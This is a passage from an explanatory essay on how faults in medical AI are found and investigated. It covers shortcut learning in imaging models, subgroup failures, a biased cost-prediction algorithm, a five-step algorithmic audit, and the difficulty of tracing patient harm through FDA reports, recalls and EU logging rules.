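The team then built fairer tests by choosing patients without fractures who resembled those with them. Matching patients by age and sex left the AUC at 0.76. Also matching them by other patient details, such as pain or a recent fall, lowered it to 0.67. When the team added the scanner, the scan's priority and other details of the hospital's process, the AUC fell to 0.52, which is about chance. The network seems to have learned very little about fractures themselves.

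This could mislead a doctor even in the hospital where the network scored well. A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen and treats the network's output as separate evidence may be counting the fall twice.

Researchers can also test a suspected shortcut by changing it directly. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes such a test of a skin-cancer classifier approved in Europe. Doctors often draw in purple ink around a mole they plan to remove, so ink may be common in training images of cancers. In the original study, Julia Winkler and colleagues (2019) compared images of 107 harmless moles with and without ink. The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the moles without ink and 58 with it, so its specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

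### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source, largely figures in scientific papers, and their negative images from another, such as the NIH. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. According to DeGrave's thesis, the AUC was 0.992 on new images from the original sources and 0.76 on images from Spanish hospitals. For networks trained on the Spanish images, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they were tested on images from the original sources. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*,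 also found that such models did well on sources they had seen and poorly on others.

The outside test showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the fault. To find it, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps and trained another network to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive. Both methods highlighted the markers for left and right. When the team swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative one rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect.

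DeGrave reports that the obvious repair, cropping the images to remove the markers, did not improve results at other hospitals, probably because the networks could use other shortcuts. Networks trained on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and period did better. They reached an AUC of 0.80 on outside data, compared with 0.70 for those trained on the earlier Spanish data, which had about 20 times as many images.

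Outside testing can miss a shortcut that works in both collections. In both, men were more likely than women to have COVID-19, and networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray. Part of the 0.76 may therefore reflect the patient's sex rather than signs of disease in the lungs.

Developers can look for some shortcuts before they train the diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small networks that each detect one kind of clue, such as image sharpness. If a network can separate positive from negative cases using only sharpness, sharpness is a possible shortcut. This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. It can find only the kinds of clue that somebody has built a detector for.

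### How an average hides a subgroup

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 96% in 95% of patients and 40% in the other 5%. Its overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 40% = 93.2%, which looks good. Among 1,000 people with the disease, it misses 38 of the 950 in the larger group and 30 of the 50 in the smaller one, so the smaller group accounts for 44% of the missed cases.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a real model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on images with a chest drain and 0.77 on those without one. Doctors insert a drain after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

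Testing at another hospital might not have exposed this fault, because other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with drains. To find it, somebody had to think of drains and label the images that contained them. Hospital records usually include age and sex, but rarely whether a drain is visible in an image.

Subgroup faults also affect foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then adapt to many tasks. In *Science Advances* in 2025, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported that such models for chest X-rays missed disease more often in marginalised groups, especially in Black women. The models' developers could have measured this from the outputs if they had data on patients' race and sex.

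### Predicting the wrong thing

Sometimes a model predicts its target accurately, but the target is wrong. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

But American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. If two people have the same illnesses and one receives $10,000 of care a year while the other receives $8,000, a model that predicts cost perfectly gives the second person a lower score. At the score that led to automatic selection for extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer's team calculated that removing this difference would raise the share of selected patients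 who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Testing the algorithm's predictions against future costs would not have revealed this, even at many more hospitals, because the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The researchers found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health. They needed health records and had to know what the algorithm was predicting, but they did not need to follow its calculations.

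### Shortcuts in language models

A language model can pass a medical test by recognising familiar questions. In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues tested six models on 68 multiple-choice questions. They replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model that could rule out the wrong options should still have chosen correctly. All six models scored lower than on the original questions, by about 9 to 38 percentage points. This suggests they relied partly on familiar patterns in the answers, although the new questions may also be harder for people.

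Models that accept images can sometimes answer questions about them from the text alone. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft reported that leading models, including GPT-5, often answered questions about medical images correctly even when the images had been removed. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

Doctors also use a patient's history, so using the text is not always a fault. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites a study in which GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images, correctly diagnosed 8.3% of 206 images without context and 29.1% with clinical information. A hospital that tested the model only on images with clinical information would not know how little it got from the images.

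Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures may no longer apply. But anyone who can send questions to a model can repeat the tests.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues combine several of these tests in a procedure that developers and hospitals can both use. It has five steps:

1. **Scoping:** The auditors write down what the model is for, who will use it and how it should help patients. They also name any outcomes so serious that they should never happen.
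2. **Mapping:** They follow the patient's path before and after the model's output and list what could go wrong.
3. **Collecting documents:** They gather descriptions of the training data, earlier test results and, if possible, the model itself.
4. **Testing:** They review the model's errors, compare subgroups and try to make the model fail.
5. **Reflection:** They decide whether to keep, restrict, change or withdraw the model, and plan the next audit.

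In the mapping step, Liu and colleagues apply failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the model as a whole and the clinical task around it, not to the network's individual weights. One row of the FMEA table might describe an unusual image that leads the model to miss a fracture, so staff send the patient home.

The auditors give each risk a priority number based on its severity, its frequency and the chance that staff would fail to catch it. In the hip-fracture audit described below, severity and frequency each ran from 1 to 4. If we multiply them, as engineers often do, a failure that could kill someone but happens at most once in six months scores 4 (4 × 1), the same as a trivial failure that happens several times a day (1 × 4). Liu and colleagues warn that the numbers are arbitrary and useful only for ranking risks, but these two failures should not rank equally.

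Testing has three parts. In error review, auditors examine every false alarm and missed case for shared patterns. In subgroup testing, they compare results by age, sex and similar characteristics, and by features identified in the FMEA, which may require new labels. If they compare 40 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look different by chance, so Liu and colleagues treat subgroup differences as leads to confirm in a larger sample. In adversarial testing, auditors deliberately change the input or collect cases they expect to be difficult, as DeGrave's team did when it swapped the X-ray markers.

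Most of this requires no access to the model's weights. Liu and colleagues argue that auditors can get most of the benefit of full access by running the model on new cases, and that developers should give hospitals a way to do this. A hospital usually can't change the model, but it can change how staff use it, for example by standardising where they place markers on X-rays. It can also agree in advance on a minimum performance below which staff stop using the model at once.

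### Auditing a hip-fracture detector

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, applied this procedure to a network that detects fractures near the top of the thigh bone. They had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, and they tested it on 400 other images from the same hospital, half of which showed a fracture.

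The network's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the radiologists, because they had no clinical information and the main analysis counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a negative answer. When the researchers counted each uncertain answer as positive or negative depending on which way it leaned, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

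The team next tried 81 images from Stanford in California, 40 of them with a fracture. The AUC was almost as high, but the results at the original operating point were very different:

| | Adelaide | Stanford, same operating point | Stanford, new operating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating point | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.0001 |
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 100% | 87.8% |

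The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high while sensitivity collapses. Suppose three fractures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 at one hospital, and three healthy hips score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If every score is half as high at a second hospital, the AUC is still 1, but a threshold of 0.62 that catches all three fractures at the first hospital catches none at the second.

At Stanford, the network missed 10 of the 40 fractures. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 60% to 86%, but even the upper end is well below the Adelaide figure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say the drop would make the system unusable there without a new operating point. They chose the new one using the same 81 images, so its results may look better than they would on other Stanford patients. A hospital would need its own images with confirmed diagnoses to set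 the operating point, and it would have no reason to try if the developer reported only the AUC.

The results in the subgroups the team had planned to check looked reassuring. The network's AUC was 0.988 in patients over 80, compared with 0.967 for the radiologists. The network did worse than the radiologists on subtle fractures, at 0.964 against 0.982, but there were only nine of these.

The most worrying pattern appeared when a radiologist reviewed the errors and found that several involved abnormal bones or joints. The team then labelled all 400 images and found six hips with severe deformities or signs of Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal structure of bone. The network was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. The confidence interval is wide, at 12% to 88%, and the team chose this group because it had noticed errors there. The result is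 a good reason to collect more such images, but hospitals can't use it to estimate how often the network fails on them.

The network also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would probably have seen. Saliency maps suggested that it concentrated on the inner edge of the bone, where radiologists look for a smooth curve called Shenton's line, and that it often ignored breaks on the outer edge. In this case the broken pieces happened to form a plausible curve. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues offer this as a possible failure mode but say that little can be concluded from one error.

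Testing can also provide evidence against a suspected fault. Badgeley and colleagues had earlier tested this network on their matched patients, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer facts to match patients on than they had for their own network, so they could not rule out every shortcut of this kind.

### Right answers from a flawed process

Liu and colleagues count a correct output as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process, because such a model is likely to fail later. A model that detects the chest drain instead of the collapsed lung makes this kind of error even when it correctly reports a collapse. Error review would miss it because reviewers start with the wrong outputs.

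If auditors suspect that a model relies on a particular clue, they can test it on cases that separate the clue from the disease. They can include cases of collapsed lungs without drains, match patients as Badgeley's team did, or add ink to harmless moles. A clue that nobody suspects is harder to find, and explanation methods may help.

DeGrave describes a later audit of five skin-lesion classifiers, including two smartphone apps. For each classifier, the team trained an image generator to make two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one it called malignant. The generator had to keep both versions realistic and similar to the original. Two dermatologists independently recorded the differences in thousands of these images, without knowing which classifier the images had been made for.

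All five classifiers used signs that dermatologists use, especially darker pigment. But they also responded to the skin around the mole, including its hair and how pink it looked. To check this, the team changed the colour of 20,260 real photographs. Making the images pinker lowered one classifier's average estimate of malignancy by up to 0.17 and raised another's. A different camera or lamp could therefore affect the result.

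This method can reveal that the colour of an area of skin matters, which a saliency map cannot do. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to pathology. But a generator may never produce some of the changes that would affect the classifier. DeGrave's team also needed the classifiers' weights, and several developers refused to share theirs.

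People still have to decide which processes are flawed. Some of the skin classifiers responded to brown spots near the mole, which may be signs of sun damage, a risk factor for melanoma. That could be a useful clue for someone using an app at home, but a dermatologist who has already considered the patient's sun exposure might count it twice.

### What this means for each view

The cases differ in what exposed the fault and in whether anyone needed the model's weights:

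| Fault | What exposed it | Weights needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia network used the hospital | Outside patients, and separate scores for each hospital | No |
| Fracture detector needed a new operating point | Outside patients | No |
| Hip network used facts about patients and their care | Matched patients | No |
| Skin classifier responded to ink | The same moles with and without ink | No |
| Collapsed-lung model used chest drains | Subgroup labels | No |
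| Fracture detector failed on abnormal bones | Error review, then subgroup labels | No |
| Care algorithm favoured white patients | Questioning the training target | No |
| COVID-19 networks used X-ray markers | Outside patients, then saliency maps and generated images | For the maps |
| Skin classifiers used the colour of nearby skin | Generated images | Yes |

Researchers found most of these faults from outputs alone, which supports relying on tested performance. But the table includes only faults that somebody found. A fault that can be discovered only by examining a model's internals would be missing from the table if nobody had examined them.

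An average score on more patients from the same source would have missed nearly every fault in the table. London's argument therefore depends on tests like those in the audit, with patients from other sources, subgroup labels and deliberate attempts to make the model fail. The FDA summaries that Lin and colleagues examined rarely contain enough detail to show that developers have run such tests.

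Readable models have an advantage when nobody suspects a problem, as with the asthma rule in the pneumonia study. Readability would have helped less with the care algorithm. A simple formula for predicting cost would probably have looked sensible, since it would have given higher scores to patients with more illnesses. Its readers would still have had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

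Explanations were most useful to researchers who studied many images and then tested what they found. Several groups that built the early COVID-19 networks had also published saliency maps, but DeGrave and colleagues note that these groups showed only one to three X-rays each and reported no shortcuts. DeGrave's team concludes that explainable AI should be "a prerequisite to clinical deployment". Their results support using it to look for shortcuts that outside tests can miss, but the fall in AUC from 0.992 to 0.76 was reason enough to keep those networks out of hospitals.

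## Can the cause of patient harm be established afterwards?

Some faults will get past every test and reach patients. When a patient is harmed, someone has to work out whether the AI system contributed. The TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, illustrates how hard this can be. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi in 2021, about three years after the device went on sale. According to a Reuters investigation in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events since. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

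In most of the injury reports, TruDi allegedly misled surgeons about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull by mistake. Two patients had strokes after an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. Both are suing in Texas and allege that the AI contributed. One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The other patient alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology.

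Nobody has confirmed these reports or allegations. Acclarent denies the claims in both lawsuits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. Both lawsuits were ongoing in February 2026.

### What would settle the TruDi question

Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years), but they do not include the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would hardly have changed. Lawsuits and news stories can also prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored.

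Investigators would therefore need to know how many operations surgeons performed with each version of the software. Suppose there were 2 injuries per 10,000 operations with the old version and 6 per 10,000 with the new one. At the old rate, two of every six later injuries would have happened anyway, so the change could account for the other four. If nothing else had changed, including the difficulty of the operations, this would be strong evidence against the new version, but it would not identify which patients the new version had harmed.

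A surgical navigation system tracks an instrument and matches its position to a scan made earlier. If staff align the patient's head badly with the scan, the instrument will appear in the wrong place however good the AI is. To find out what harmed a particular patient, an investigator would need the scan that staff loaded, the instrument positions that the system recorded, and the picture on the surgeon's screen.

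Acclarent said the machine-learning software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the doctor chooses. Tracking an instrument is a different task, and the public evidence does not show whether one affected the other. With complete recordings, an investigator might be able to replay the operation with the machine-learning functions switched off. If the instrument still appeared in the wrong place, those functions probably were not the cause.

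Manufacturers sometimes have the data to answer such questions. At least 16 reports to the FDA claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one abnormal rhythm that the device had missed. It said some of the other incidents involved problems displaying data, and it had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some. If Medtronic is right, counting these reports as 16 AI failures would greatly overstate the number. But the company has an interest in the answer, and it declined to explain fully what went wrong in each incident, so outsiders can't check its conclusions.

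### What the FDA's reports can show

An adverse event report is a notice to a regulator that a device malfunctioned or may have contributed to an injury or death. The FDA collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE. More than 95% of them come from manufacturers, according to RAPS's *Nearly one third of device adverse event reports*. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies bacteria and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 (63%) of these reports.

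Babic and colleagues say that the concentration is even higher, with fewer than five devices accounting for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own breakdown does not support the 98% figure, because the four largest product categories contain 776 reports, or 82%. The reports are highly concentrated either way, but it is less clear that AI devices are unusual in this.

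The number of reports is also a poor guide to danger. A company that reports every complaint will look worse than one that reports few. Many complaints about the glucose monitor involved user errors, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. The only two reports classified as deaths also concerned this monitor, but according to both, the device was not involved. A system for remotely monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

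Many reports lack basic facts, and the gaps are larger for AI devices:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Without the location, nobody could tell from the database that, for example, five reports of missed fractures all came from one hospital with a new scanner.

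It can also be unclear whether a wrong output is a malfunction. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease that the patient turns out not to have. This case alone does not show that the device is faulty, because even if it were perfectly calibrated, 20 of every 100 patients given that figure would not have the disease. If only 30 of the 100 had the disease, the device would clearly be faulty, but a report about any one patient would not reveal the fault.

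Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may include unrecognised AI errors, as well as many faults unrelated to AI.

### Late and missing reports

Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report an adverse event after they learn of it. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis that found over 1.2 million late reports. For more than 400,000 of these, the manufacturer had known about the event for over six months before reporting it.

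*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of summary reports, in which a company covers several events in one filing. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended this practice, but continued to allow it through exemptions it never made public. In 57% of the summary reports, companies described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. In 11%, they wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

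Both studies covered medical devices in general, so they do not show that AI makers report less reliably than other device makers. But AI errors may be especially easy to miss. A patient with a broken implant usually knows something is wrong with it, whereas a patient whose cancer a model failed to detect may never learn that the hospital used a model.

### Why recall studies seem to disagree

A manufacturer that recalls a product, by removing or correcting it, should explain what went wrong. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, examined 162 recalls of AI devices that reached the market through the 510(k) procedure. In 37 of them (23%), the stated cause was "under investigation by firm". The same was true of 9% of other 510(k) recalls (4,011 of 43,100) and 6% of software-related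 recalls.

These figures might mean that companies have more trouble finding faults in AI, or only that the AI recalls are more recent. For example, companies might still be investigating half of the recalls from the past year but only 5% of older ones. A group with 9% of its recalls from the past year would then have about 9% under investigation (0.09 × 50% + 0.91 × 5%), while a group with 40% from the past year would have 23%. Chen and colleagues do not give the dates of the recalls, so nobody can tell from their figures how much of the difference is due to age.

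The causes that companies do give are not very informative. The most common one for AI devices, at 42%, was "software design", which could mean a model that misses tumours or a screen that displays the wrong units. Lin and colleagues list more specific reasons for 113 recalls of 40 devices, including a probe handle that might crack, a battery that ran down too soon, and software that could bring up another patient's scan for comparison. One device accounted for 27 of the recalls. The number of recalls is therefore a poor measure of how often the models themselves fail.

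Researchers also disagree about whether companies recall AI devices more often than other devices. Lin and colleagues found recalls for 5.8% of their 691 devices and concluded that this rate was lower than for devices without AI. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 4.8% of their 903 devices. For comparison, CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry* cites a study of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, more than a tenth of which were recalled.

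The Reuters article reports that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. According to the article, that is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

The age of the devices could explain both findings. Suppose every device, with or without AI, has a 1% chance of a first recall each year. After ten years, companies will have recalled about 10% of the devices, about a tenth of those in the first year. After two years, they will have recalled only 2%, but half of those in the first year. The newer group would seem safer by its recall rate but more dangerous by its share of first-year recalls, even though the yearly risk is the same.

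The FDA has authorised about half of AI devices since 2022, so they are newer on the whole. A fair comparison would follow both kinds of device for the same length of time after authorisation. Until someone does this, the recall figures are weak evidence for either side.

### Looking at the whole clinical system

Since the databases rarely establish a cause, investigators have to examine individual cases. *After harm involving AI* (Johnston, Adams and Kalra, 2026) argues that investigators should reconstruct how the AI, the staff and the clinical setting interacted during the patient's care. The paper builds on Carl Macrae's argument that studying the technology alone cannot explain how AI contributes to harm. It argues that investigators need enough evidence to explain what happened and why, but do not need to know every internal computation. Hospitals already investigate accidents without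 full access to what a doctor was thinking.

A case in the FDA's database supports this approach. In January 2019, a patient's HeartFlow analysis, which assesses blood flow to the heart, came back negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow investigated and blamed a mistake by one of its analysts, not the software, so examining only the algorithm would have missed the cause.

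Patients can also come to harm when every component works. *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* gives the example of a correct laboratory result that appears on a separate screen where doctors don't expect it.

A harmful output, a doctor's acceptance of it and an injury to the patient are separate events, and each needs its own evidence. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of a language model that advised staff at 16 clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, but only 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In a later trial with 9,691 patients, the researchers found no significant difference in how often treatment failed and attributed no serious adverse events to the system.

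Johnston and colleagues' approach is harder to apply when the fault lies in the model. The collapsed-lung detector described earlier did worse on patients without a chest drain. If it missed a collapsed lung and a doctor sent the patient home, a reconstruction of that patient's care would show that the score was low and the doctor trusted it. The hospital might then tell doctors to check more carefully, but it would not learn why the score was low, and the next patient without a drain would face the same risk.

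Finding such a fault requires evidence from outside the patient's own case, though Johnston and colleagues are right that it does not require tracing every computation. The algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their costs would be even harder to investigate afterwards, because a Black patient who narrowly missed selection would have an ordinary-looking record and probably nobody would report an incident.

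### Working through an investigation

An invented case shows what a fuller investigation would involve. A man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. A model gives his X-ray a score of 0.22 for a collapsed lung, below the threshold of 0.50, so it raises no alert. A doctor sends him home, and he returns that night in a critical condition.

The investigator starts by finding out which version of the software was running. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot understand why a new version gives a different output for the same input. The cause may be retraining, a new threshold or a change in how the software prepares the data. Software updates are common, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received them. If the current version gives the man's X-ray a score of 0.71,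 an investigator who tested only that version would wrongly conclude that the model had worked.

Next, the investigator recovers the image. The copy in the hospital's archive may differ from the one the model received, because other software may have cropped or compressed the image on its way to the model. The investigator needs either the exact input or a record of every step that changed the image.

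With the old version and the right image, the investigator can rerun the case. A score of 0.22 would mean that both are probably correct, while 0.64 would mean that something is still different, such as a setting that nobody recorded.

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) compares this step to rechallenge, a drug safety method in which a doctor gives a patient a suspected drug again to see if the reaction returns. For AI, the paper recommends reproducing the error and then testing each part of the system to find the one responsible. Rerunning a model is much safer than rechallenge, but it reproduces only the output, so it cannot show that the output harmed the patient.

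The investigator then edits the image. Moving the left/right marker makes no difference, but adding a chest drain raises the score from 0.22 to 0.81. The edited image might be misleading because it looks unnatural, so the investigator also checks real patients. The model missed 60 of 200 collapsed-lung patients without a drain, but only 10 of 200 with one. This is strong evidence that the model relies on drains.

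There may be other causes too. The investigator checks that the X-ray belonged to the right patient and that the scanner was working properly, and discovers that a technician had recently changed the exposure setting. Correcting the exposure raises the score to 0.35, which is still below the operating point, so it would not have produced an alert.

Finally, the investigator traces what the doctor saw and did. If the hospital's logs show that the doctor opened the model's result at 9:14 p.m. and discharged the man at 9:20 without opening the X-ray, the doctor probably relied on the model. If the doctor discharged him at 9:05, before the result was ready, the low score could not have influenced that decision, although a correct alert might have led staff to call him back. Medical experts would still have to judge whether earlier treatment would have prevented the harm.

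Drug safety experts do not expect certainty from such inquiries. Balendran and colleagues describe a scale that rates the link between a drug and a reaction from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", with further categories for cases with too little information. With full records, an investigator might rate the model's contribution to this man's injury as "probable".

### Missing records and opacity

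Different obstacles can stop the inquiry at each step:

| Question | What could prevent an answer |
|---|---|
| Which version was running? | Nobody recorded it |
| What did the model receive? | Nobody kept the image or a record of how software altered it |
| Does the model give the same output again? | The maker deleted the old version, or the model adds chance on purpose |
| What in the image led to the low score? | Opacity, unless someone suspects the right feature |
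| Was something wrong before the image reached the model? | The scanner's records are missing |
| What did the doctor see and do? | The system did not log when the doctor opened the result |

Missing records can stop the inquiry at almost every step, while opacity mainly affects one. That step is an important one, though.

In the invented case, the investigator found the shortcut because somebody thought to check whether drains mattered. Otherwise, the investigator could still have shown that the model missed the collapsed lung and that the doctor relied on it. That might be enough for a court to award compensation or for the hospital to stop using the model, but not to warn other hospitals which patients were at risk or to be confident that a new version had removed the fault. Saliency maps or a search of the model's internal features might give the investigator an idea to test, but they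 might also reveal nothing useful.

Missing records could also affect who wins a lawsuit. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controls, which she considers consistent with existing case law. That possibility gives hospitals and manufacturers a reason to keep their logs, although a ruling against a company that deleted them would not reveal what had happened.

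Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that every report of an AI incident should include the software version, the input, the output, the user's response and the resulting harm. Where possible, it should also state how many patients the system had been used on. With that information, investigators could have answered several of the questions about TruDi much sooner.

### European duties to keep evidence

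Two European Union laws require some of these records. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) explains how both would apply to a system that looks for prostate cancer on scans. The older law, the Medical Device Regulation, is already in force and gives manufacturers two days to report a serious threat to public health, ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. Manufacturers must then investigate and send the authorities a final report.

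The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most medical devices that use AI:

- **Logging:** The system must record events automatically, and manufacturers and hospitals must keep the logs for at least six months.
- **Transparency:** Manufacturers must give hospitals instructions for use, and the staff who oversee the system must be able to interpret its outputs and override them.
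- **Investigation:** Manufacturers must investigate serious incidents promptly with the hospital's help, and the system's state must remain available as evidence.

Authorities can demand documents, logs and data and, when justified, the source code.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

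Six months is a short time to keep medical evidence. If a model misses a small tumour, the patient may not find out for two years, by which time the hospital could have lawfully deleted the logs. A log is also of limited use if nobody has kept the version of the software it describes.

Ferrario and Hatherley also point out that many updates can change a model's outputs without being large enough to require a new assessment under the AI Act. Telling doctors about every update would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting thresholds in advance and informing users when a change exceeds them. For example, a hospital might warn doctors if an update changes the result for more than 1% of a fixed set of old scans. The same comparison would later help an investigator work out when a fault first appeared.

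### Who will investigate

The US FDA has contracted ECRI, a nonprofit that works on medical device safety, to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced this in November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but Schabacker gave no timetable. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports.

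A report might alert ECRI to a missed collapsed lung, and continuous monitoring could then show how many other patients the model had scored and whether its errors became more common after an update. The TruDi reports lack a comparable count of uses. Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide in advance who has authority to take a device offline, so that staff don't have to settle this while patients are at risk.

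The FDA has fewer experts to interpret the results than at the start of 2025. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the agency's main technical units had lost their jobs or left. Their work included trying to make models fail before doctors used them. A government spokesperson said the agency was still recruiting AI experts.

England has an independent organisation for investigating patient safety, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). On August 6, 2026, it announced an investigation into software that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes, according to Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS from compliance questions to formal investigation*. HSSIB's *The use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* warns that the routes for reporting AI incidents may not be mature enough to reveal new risks.

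HSSIB may not remain independent for long, because the government plans to transfer its functions to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services. The government argues that this will help turn lessons into action. James Titcombe, chief executive of Patient Safety Watch, replies that regulation and safety investigation have different purposes, and cites Macrae's warning that health care could lose the ability to investigate whole systems just when that ability is most needed. Staff may also be less willing to explain how they used an AI system if the investigator works for the organisation that can penalise their hospital.
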